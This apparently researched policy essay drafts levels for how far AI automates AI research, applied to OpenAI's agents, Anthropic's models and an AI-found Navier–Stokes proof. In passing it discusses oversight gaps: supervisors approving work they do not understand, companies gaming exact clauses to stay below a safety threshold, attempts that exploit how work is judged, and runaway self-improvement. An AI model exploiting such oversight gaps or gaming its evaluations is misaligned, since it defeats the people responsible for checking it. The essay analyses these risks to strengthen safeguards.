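Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and investment in the organisation. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

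Google's experience suggests that a company can have AI write most of its code without working much faster, presumably because writing code is only part of the work or because people still have to step in so often. Claude writing a large majority of Anthropic's code therefore can't explain the doubling by itself.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November and covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, since AI's contribution could grow while other contributions shrink, and the lab may have sped up since then. An executive's remark without a figure is much weaker evidence than an index,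 though outsiders can't recalculate the index.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR also read a private version of that month's Risk Report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as more hesitant. In that version, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up was slightly below two times and thought this was probably too high, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

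In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it, because the pace of progress had doubled and AI was the likely reason. METR itself had said only that a crossing by July was plausible, and it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced to investors that it had met the threshold.

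The best counterargument is that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because of reasoning training, not coding agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger nostalgebraist started in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. That change coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit a year later.

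Supporters of METR's reading can reply that the speed-up has lasted. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has gone on so long. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, which weakens this argument. The redacted evidence may well contain a stronger one, since METR had internal records that could separate the effects of AI from those of new training methods, but the public can't check it.

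Even on METR's figures, Anthropic may not yet have met the observed-progress part of its test. The present rate must also be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the old rate was 1 and the present rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, other causes account for 0.18, so the company would now be moving at 1.18 without AI. The present rate is only 1.6 times that. On the same assumptions, the present rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one to meet the requirement, which is near the top of METR's interval.

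This calculation treats the causes as additive and relies on a share that METR calls a guess. It still shows why a company could sincerely hesitate at 1.9. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and METR found nothing likely to stop the acceleration, so the November decision seems reasonable. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, Anthropic has taken on its extra duties too early, which is a less harmful mistake than taking them on too late.

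### Choosing what to work on

METR's assessment concerns a company where people still direct the research. A Level 4 system would also have to decide which questions deserve months of work. Two studies from August 2026 suggest that this is much harder for models than answering a question someone else has chosen.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is a strong result for inventing methods, which RE-Bench hardly tests. But people had already identified these failures and could measure them, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever worked.

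*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement without that feedback. A model sees two proposals for safety research and picks the better one. Its score is how often it matches experts' labels over 92 pairs. The best model matched them 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

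A score of 60% on 92 pairs means about 55 correct answers. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and if ten models guessed, the best of them would do so about a third of the time. So it isn't clear that any model has shown real judgement on this test. The difference between 60% and 77% also grows when choices build on one another. If a judge picks the best of eight proposals over any rival at those rates, that proposal wins a three-round knockout 22% of the time with the model as judge and 46% of the time with a person. Guessing would give 12.5%.

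There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The proposals concern safety, and models might be better or worse at judging ideas for making AI more capable. The experts' labels are also opinions, which people match only 77% of the time, so a model with unusually good judgement could score lower for disagreeing with them. A better test would have models pick which of two finished projects had worked. Some of OpenAI's pretraining researchers have also started to credit Codex with a part in their ideas, although a person still has to recognise when an idea developed in conversation is good.

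### Drafting the Level 4 row

The clause on direction is the hardest to word. A first attempt could be:

> Chooses its own research questions.

Any chatbot can produce a list of research questions, so this would be met by models far below Level 4. The clause has to say what the choices cover and how good they must be:

> The AI decides which research to start, continue and drop, and how to divide computing power. Its choices lead to at least as much progress as the staff's would have.

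A company could test this by splitting a research budget in half. The model would choose the projects for one half, and staff would choose them for the other. The same agents would carry out all the projects, and the company would compare the results after six months. A single comparison would be noisy, because one lucky project could decide it, but the company would learn more from repeating the test than from any survey.

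| Dimension | Level 4 clause | Supporting result | Evidence mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Does every kind of work that the company's AI researchers and engineers would do without AI, and meets the reliability clause in each | OpenAI's agents succeed unaided at 25% to 79% of delegated tasks, depending on the kind of work | Extrapolated |
| Length | Keeps a line of research going for a year or more, through projects that depend on one another | METR's and OpenAI's results on tasks of hours | Extrapolated |
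| Direction, judging ideas | Picks the better of two research proposals as often as experienced researchers do | 60% for the best model on *TASTE*, against an estimated 77% for people | Extrapolated |
| Direction, choosing the work | Decides which research to start, continue and drop, and how to divide computing power, and its choices lead to at least as much progress as the staff's would have | None | No evidence |
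| Reliability | Completes nineteen projects in twenty to the standard the company sets for its staff, with nobody standing by to take over; a sound experiment with a disappointing result counts as complete | None for long projects without supervision | No evidence |
| Cost | Costs no more than five times as much as the whole research staff, with failed projects and people's remaining time included | OpenAI's spending on agents that assist its staff | Extrapolated |

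People can still state the company's aims at this level and refuse permission for a project. If they have to refuse because the system chooses projects poorly, it has failed the clause on choosing the work.

An evidence mark shows what kind of evidence exists, and that evidence may count against current models. For example, the clause on judging ideas is marked "extrapolated" because *TASTE* used safety proposals, and the results so far suggest that models would fail the clause.

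Progress on the length clause can be projected from the trend in time horizons. Going from METR's 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about seven doublings, or two and a half years at one doubling every 131 days. Reliability can't be projected in a comparable way. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's October rates, a 95% success rate on three-month projects would require a 50% horizon of about 43,000 hours, or more than twenty working years. That is too far to extrapolate the curve for a useful estimate of when a system might meet the reliability clause.

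The cost limit could be stricter than it looks. At $100 an hour, a researcher costs $800 a day, so the limit is $4,000. OpenAI's researchers already used an average of at least $3,260 of agent time a day in October, while still doing much of the work themselves. But list prices probably exceed what the agents cost OpenAI to run, and many AI researchers earn far more than $100 an hour.

Benjamin Todd, in a forecast quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. He predicts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Anthropic's figures measure shares of existing work, and most of the growth so far has come from work that people had chosen. If models' judgement of ideas keeps lagging behind their other abilities, the last part of the research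 could take much longer to automate than the rest.

### Two tests joined by "or"

A company can double its pace of progress with systems no higher than Level 3, while people still choose every research question. Suppose such systems take over work that used to fill 95% of researchers' time, and supervising them takes one twentieth as long as doing that work. For every 100 hours the research used to take, people would spend 5 hours on the remaining work and just under 5 on supervision. This would make them about ten times as productive, which is the gain Cotra's calculation requires for a doubling. Supervision could take this little time at the Level 3 limit of one correction per working day if each correction took no more than 24 minutes.

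Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace of progress with less automation than the Level 3 breadth clause requires. Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August, well short of the required half, and staff described AI mainly as an assistant. METR (2026) had warned in May that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it.

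Anthropic is therefore right to join the two tests in its policy with "or". If a company had to meet both, it could make several years' worth of progress at double speed and stay below the threshold because it hadn't fully replaced its researchers. The replacement test is still useful because a company short of computing power might automate all of its research without speeding up much.

The threshold can be met either by AI that replaces research teams or by a doubling in the pace of progress, so an announcement that a company has crossed it can describe two very different situations. In a company where people still direct the research, they could slow it down, and the main danger is that they have half as long to check each generation of models before the next arrives. In a company where AI chooses and carries out the research, the people responsible may no longer understand it well enough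 to check it at all. Extra time for testing would help a good deal in the first company but much less in the second, which would also need a way to check work its staff no longer do. A company that announces a crossing should say which test it has met, and its policy should set safeguards for each.

The acceleration test applies to a company rather than a model, so a regulator would need regular data on each company's pace of progress, computing power and staff to use it. Much of what METR saw on those subjects is still redacted.

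## The complete draft descriptors, tried on three cases

The clauses for the four levels came from different kinds of evidence, so they need a few changes to fit into one table. Level 1 now counts the hours of a skilled person who is new to the project, as Level 2 already did. Levels 3 and 4 count the hours of the company's own staff. That leaves a wide gap between the eight newcomer hours of Level 2 and the three staff days of Level 3. Another gap lies between four projects in five at the top of Level 3 and nineteen in twenty at Level 4. A system that falls in either gap belongs to the lower level.

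Some conditions appeared in only one or two of the earlier drafts. They now apply throughout:

- A system must also meet the clauses of the levels below.
- It must reach the stated success rate in each kind of work that its breadth clause names.
- An attempt that exploits the way people or programs judge the work is a failure. At Levels 3 and 4, a sound experiment with a disappointing result is a success.
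- Costs include failed attempts and people's time. At Level 1, that covers the time someone spends writing the scoring program.

| Dimension | Level 1, part-tasks | Level 2, whole tasks | Level 3, supervised projects | Level 4, team replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Makes existing training code more efficient and runs small machine learning experiments (*measured*) | Speeds up training code, trains small models and writes software that helps other models do a task (*measured*). Carries out small, self-contained experiments on a question someone else has chosen (*extrapolated*) | Carries out supervised projects in kinds of work that would fill at least half of the research staff's time without AI; the tester lists the kinds left out (*extrapolated*) | Does every kind of work that the company's AI researchers and engineers would do without AI (*extrapolated*) |
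| Length | Does work that would take a skilled person new to the project up to about four hours (*measured*) | Does tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project up to about eight hours (*measured*) | Carries out projects that would take a member of staff from three working days to about three months (*extrapolated*) | Keeps a line of research going for a year or more, through projects that depend on one another (*extrapolated*) |
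| Direction | Works alone once people have supplied the goal, starting code, computing environment and scoring program (*measured*) | Works without help from written instructions that give the goal, the materials and the standard for success; people choose the task and check the result (*measured*) | Starts from a general request; people choose the question and approve the result (*measured*). Needs no more than one correction for each working day the project would take a person (*extrapolated*). Changes its plan when a result contradicts it, without a prompt (*no evidence*) | Picks the better of two research proposals as often as experienced researchers do (*extrapolated*). Decides which research to start, continue and drop, and how to divide computing power, and its choices lead to at least as much progress as the staff's would have (*no evidence*) |
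| Reliability | Succeeds in one attempt in ten at the bottom of the level and nine in ten at the top (*measured*) | Succeeds in half of its attempts at eight-hour tasks at the bottom, by criteria fixed beforehand (*measured*), and in four out of five at the top (*extrapolated*) | Reaches a result the supervisor accepts, without the supervisor taking over, in half of its projects at the bottom and four in five at the top (*extrapolated*) | Completes nineteen projects in twenty to the standard the company sets for its staff, with nobody standing by to take over (*no evidence*) |
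| Cost | Costs no more than five times as much as a person doing the work once (*extrapolated*) | Costs no more than five times as much as a person doing the work, and takes less of people's time than doing it themselves (*extrapolated*) | Costs no more than five times as much as the staff who would otherwise do the project, and takes less of people's time than doing it themselves (*extrapolated*) | Costs no more than five times as much as the whole research staff (*extrapolated*) |

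Of the 25 clauses, nine are measured, thirteen are extrapolated and three have no evidence. Eight of the nine measured clauses are in Levels 1 and 2, and none are in Level 4.

### The least that would count as Level 4

The target descriptor for Level 4 could read:

> For a year, an AI system runs a company's AI research and engineering. It chooses the projects, carries them out and drops those that aren't working. People state the company's aims and can refuse permission, but they don't correct the work. The system's choices lead to as much progress as the staff's would have with the same agents. In every kind of work, 95% of projects meet the company's standard for its staff. The whole effort costs five times what the staff would.

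This system counts because the company no longer needs anyone to do or steer the research, even though the system is expensive and no better than the people it could replace.

A task can help to place the line only if Level 3 systems usually fail it. That rules out speeding up code, and even completing a single long project well. More suitable tasks would include:

- Taking over a research programme midway. Testers hand over the code, notes and results of a dozen real projects as they stood a year ago, and the system decides which to continue. The testers know how each project turned out. They would have to use unpublished projects, so that the model couldn't have learned the outcomes in training.
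- Seeing a large training run through from the plan to the finished model. The testers plant faults along the way, including some that set off no alarm, such as a batch of data that the run reads twice.
- Competing with the staff in the split-budget trial proposed for the clause on choosing the work.

The success rate would be the hardest part to show. Even if the system never failed, testers would need 59 projects to be 95% confident that its true success rate was at least nineteen in twenty, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. One failure would raise the number of projects to 93. No company will run 59 three-month trials before deciding on safeguards, so most of this evidence would have to come from records of everyday use.

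The Illinois State Board of Education's *Guiding Questions for Reviewing Performance Level Descriptors* includes a useful test of whether descriptors stick to observable results and avoid suggesting what caused them. The target descriptor mostly passes, although "as much progress as the staff's" needs a comparison group. The separate check for acceleration fails because someone has to judge whether automation caused the faster progress, which is another reason to keep that check out of the grid.

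### Two sentences for the public

A reporting descriptor may describe performance at the bottom, middle or top of a level, according to Michaels and colleagues. The one below describes the bottom, so it would be true of every system at Level 4:

> This company's AI systems can do all the work of its AI researchers and engineers, including deciding what to research, for no more than five times what those people cost. In a year of trials, at least 19 of every 20 projects met the standard the company sets for its staff, and nobody had to take over.

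No company could publish this descriptor yet, because a reporting descriptor has to rest on results that no company has. A company that had them should put its own figures in the second sentence. The wording leaves out "superhuman" and "self-improving" because the trials wouldn't have tested for either, and readers would probably remember those words better than anything else.

### OpenAI's agents in October 2026

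Two careful raters could put OpenAI's agents at different levels, even though OpenAI published success rates for the agents, which should make this the easiest case. In October the agents finished 35% of tasks in the four- to eight-hour band without human intervention, and Level 2 requires half.

A rater who takes those hours at face value would stop at Level 1. Another might assume that OpenAI estimated the hours for its own staff, convert them to newcomer hours and choose Level 2. The phrase "new to the project" causes the disagreement, though neither rater has misread it. OpenAI could settle the question by saying whose hours it estimated, or by timing a few newcomers on a sample of the tasks.

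"Without help" is also imprecise, because people could intervene less often simply because they are paying less attention. Infobae reports that, at busy times, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. Someone watching four agents will miss mistakes they would have corrected if they were watching one. Some results counted as unaided successes may therefore contain errors nobody has found.

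The raters could also disagree about breadth. The agents' worst result, 25%, was for code that runs finished models for users, which Level 2 doesn't include. Their 29% for building environments to train or test models is closer to the Level 2 clause on software for other models, so a strict rater might count this result against them. But the published figure isn't broken down by task length, so it can't show whether the agents complete half of the eight-hour tasks.

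The agents may be better than their rating in at least one respect. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Colleagues attribute this to agents being good at fixing research infrastructure, a skill that the breadth clauses for Levels 1 and 2 leave out.

Neither rater would choose Level 3. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to review closely before running anything at a larger scale. Researchers working on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring named main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and credited all of them to people. One pretraining researcher claimed to still be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

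OpenAI doesn't seem to have met the acceleration check either. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the index, but an increase of about 17% is far short of a doubling.

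### Anthropic's models from August to October 2026

Anthropic's models reach Level 2 more clearly. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, at 16 hours or more. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Even the lower limit is above the eight hours Level 2 requires, and Anthropic had stronger models by August.

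Raters would disagree about Level 3. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, about half of what the breadth clause requires. But Claude led or collaborated on over 90% of the work, and a rater might count all of that, because "supervised projects" could include work in which a person makes every decision and the model carries out the pieces. The clause is meant more narrowly, so it should say "leads projects from a general request to a result, under supervision". That wording would exclude mere collaboration and keep Anthropic at Level 2.

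The reliability evidence looks stronger. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is within the Level 3 range of 50% to 80%, and a loosely specified task has a lot in common with a general request, so a generous rater would accept it. A strict rater would object that the figure covers only coding and that a hard coding task isn't necessarily a three-day project.

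People were also still supplying many of the ideas. 80,000 Hours quotes an Anthropic researcher who had seen promising directions emerge because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". That is a very productive way to work, but each trial may be no more than a Level 2 task.

The acceleration check gives a different result from the grid. The philosopher Toby Ord objects to METR's estimate of a doubled pace because one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run. Larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If we allow for that jump, the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on the redacted evidence.

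The check also counts expected acceleration, so readers can apply it without settling this argument. Anthropic based its November announcement to investors on both the present pace and what it expects from its next models, according to 80,000 Hours.

However, the word "expects" makes the verdict depend on the company's candour, so a company that kept a gloomy forecast to itself would appear to pass. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The check would be safer if it read "the company or an independent reviewer with access to its data expects".

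### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can break down was one of the Millennium Prize problems and had been an open question for roughly nine decades. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reported OpenAI's September announcement that an internal model had solved it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) puts the effort at about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. The result doesn't reach even Level 1 on breadth because it wasn't AI research, though as an intellectual achievement it exceeds anything the table requires. The same model may be very good at AI research, but we would need other evidence to show that.

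**Length.** The agents worked for a combined total of up to 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. But the scale measures length in human time, and METR takes its human times from people who succeeded. No person had succeeded at this task, so there was no human time to use. One rater might enter several decades and choose Level 4, while another might leave the cell blank because the phrase "would take a person" applies only if a person can do the task. Leaving the cell blank is probably more honest, because a problem can stay open for decades without many people working on it.

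**Direction.** "Solve this problem" is a short request, so a rater could call it general and choose Level 3. But it defines success exactly, and a computer can check the proof, so another rater would choose Level 1. The word "general" causes this disagreement, because a brief request can still make clear what counts as success. "A request that leaves the method and the standard of success open" would be clearer and would rule out Level 3 here. How much help people gave is also in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

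**Reliability.** The success rate could be as low as one in 10,000 if each agent made a separate attempt, but it is 100% if the whole group made one attempt. Counting the group's work as one attempt fits the scale better, because "an AI system" can mean many copies working together, but the clause should define an attempt as everything the system does within one budget. Even then, a single success is weak evidence of the rate, especially as companies are more likely to announce their successes than their failures.

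**Cost.** The run used about 110,000 eight-hour agent days. These would cost about $63 million at $570 each, the lowest average price consistent with OpenAI's October figures for its coding agents, but the agents that found the proof may have cost much more or much less. At $63 million, the run meets the limit if the human work it replaced would have cost at least $12.5 million, or about 63 working years at $100 an hour. Mathematicians have very likely spent more than that on the problem without solving it.

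### Should strength in one dimension offset weakness in another?

After rating a system on each dimension, a tester has to combine the ratings. On this scale, the overall rating is the lowest one, whereas most school tests add up the marks. The next table compares this rule with a simple average, which stands in for the school method. Where a more favourable reading is defensible, the ratings use it. Anthropic's reliability rating is quite generous as a result, and its cost rating assumes prices like OpenAI's.

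| | OpenAI, October | Anthropic, August to October | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Length | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Direction | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reliability | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cost | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Lowest rating** | **Level 2** | **Level 2** | **No level** |
| **Average, rounded** | **2.2, Level 2** | **2.6, Level 3** | **2.0, Level 2** |

The choice of rule doesn't change OpenAI's level, but it moves Anthropic up a level. It also gives the Navier–Stokes agents the same level in AI research as OpenAI's research agents because of a mathematical proof. That result is absurd, and it comes from letting length and cost make up for a complete lack of breadth.

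Letting strengths offset weaknesses makes more sense for pupils than for AI systems. The Illinois State Board of Education writes of "multiple pathways to proficiency" because pupils rely on different strengths, and a child who is weak at geometry but excellent at fractions may well be proficient in mathematics overall. A company can't replace its staff with an AI system that excels at some tasks but fails at others, because people still have to do whatever the system can't.

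Relying on the lowest rating also has a serious drawback. A system could be at Level 4 on everything except direction, where it still needs Level 2 instructions. Its lowest rating is 2, so it gets the same label as OpenAI's October agents, although it may be only one improvement away from replacing the staff. Its average is 3.6, which rounds to Level 4. For a safety threshold, a late warning is worse than an occasional false alarm.

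The lowest rating should probably decide the level, with the average used only as a warning. A company could promise a full outside examination of any system whose average reaches 3.5, and publish all five ratings alongside the level. The average shouldn't be used for more than that because it treats the step from Level 1 to Level 2 as equal to the step from Level 3 to Level 4, which nobody has shown to be true.

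### Published metrics, but no limits

The rating tables use metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish, such as the share of work that AI leads and the success rate on delegated tasks. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observed in October, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, that neither company had proposed values of these metrics that would trigger limits. Anthropic's policy names a doubling in the pace of progress, but nothing happens automatically when Claude leads 50%, or even 90%, of the research. After Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications, according to 80,000 Hours.

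A company could commit to an outside examination when AI leads half of its research work, or when its agents complete half of their three-day projects without anyone taking over. These starting values come from the lower edge of Level 3 in the descriptors, not from an estimate of danger, so they are better suited to prompting an examination than to halting development.

Bodkin and colleagues prefer a trigger that doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. They propose audits in which an independent auditor picks an important piece of research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defense. If they can't explain it between them, they must stop developing that work until they can. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions.

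The audits would catch a problem that the table misses. An agent could meet every clause of Level 3 while its supervisor approved results without understanding them. OpenAI's intervention rate wouldn't reveal this either, because a researcher who sends work back after a program crashes counts the same as one who finds a flaw in the reasoning. The audits would take up researchers' time, and they would need their own descriptors because two auditors might well disagree about what counts as adequate understanding.

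### Objections to the scale as a whole

AI abilities may be too uneven for any ordered scale on which each level includes the ones below it. OpenAI's systems solved a famous mathematical problem in 88 hours, but the company's agents fail more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

But the levels are ordered by how much work they leave for people, which doesn't have to match how hard the work is for a model. If a system can choose research questions brilliantly but can't complete a well-specified task, someone still has to complete those tasks, so the low rating is correct. The objection would become serious if new systems often met Level 4 clauses before Level 3 ones. The middle levels would then give no warning, and five separate ratings with no overall level would be more useful. So far, OpenAI's success rates fall as tasks get longer, which gives some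 support to the order on at least one dimension.

Another objection is that descriptors written after seeing the evidence will end up describing the tests that happen to exist. This is partly true of the lower levels. The Level 1 breadth clause names two kinds of work because RE-Bench had clear results for them, and 80% became the top of Level 2 because METR publishes 80% horizons. School tests have the same problem. Michaels and colleagues report that descriptors based on a single edition of a test may not fit pupils' performance on later editions. Some specialists therefore recommend updating the descriptors regularly, but then parents may not understand why they keep changing.

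The complaint is much weaker at Level 4, where the policy threshold lies. Level 4's breadth and cost clauses come from the companies' own policies, and its clause on choosing the work isn't based on any test. For the lower levels, an outsider could draw tasks at random from Epoch AI's list of over sixty and ask raters which clause covers each one. Neither Level 1 nor Level 2 mentions diagnosing a failed training run, so that task would immediately expose a gap. A panel should fix such gaps before a company adopts the wording.

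Exact wording can also help a company that wants to stay just below a safety threshold. The company might keep improving its models but have humans do one kind of work, such as launching training runs, and then point out that Level 4 requires the system to do every kind. The definition of "does" is meant to prevent this, and an outside tester could apply it by asking the system to launch a run. The tester should also keep the tasks secret and change them often.

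Outside testing doesn't answer a deeper version of this objection. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk. One of the 25 said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger of runaway self-improvement. The clauses are open to this criticism, because a system that completes seventeen projects in twenty could be just as dangerous as one that completes nineteen, and the danger doesn't jump when costs reach five times the staff's pay.

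Vague wording has also failed, though. Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on what an "entry-level researcher" was, and the company then withdrew that threshold as its models came close to it. When an exact clause is wrong, people can at least notice and correct it. The acceleration check also catches some of the dangerous cases that the wording misses, because a company that designs its systems around the clauses will still cross the threshold if its progress doubles. The check won't catch a company that is short of computing power, automates nearly everything without speeding up, and keeps one employee to press the launch button. Only an outside test of what the systems can do would catch that company, so the test can't be optional.
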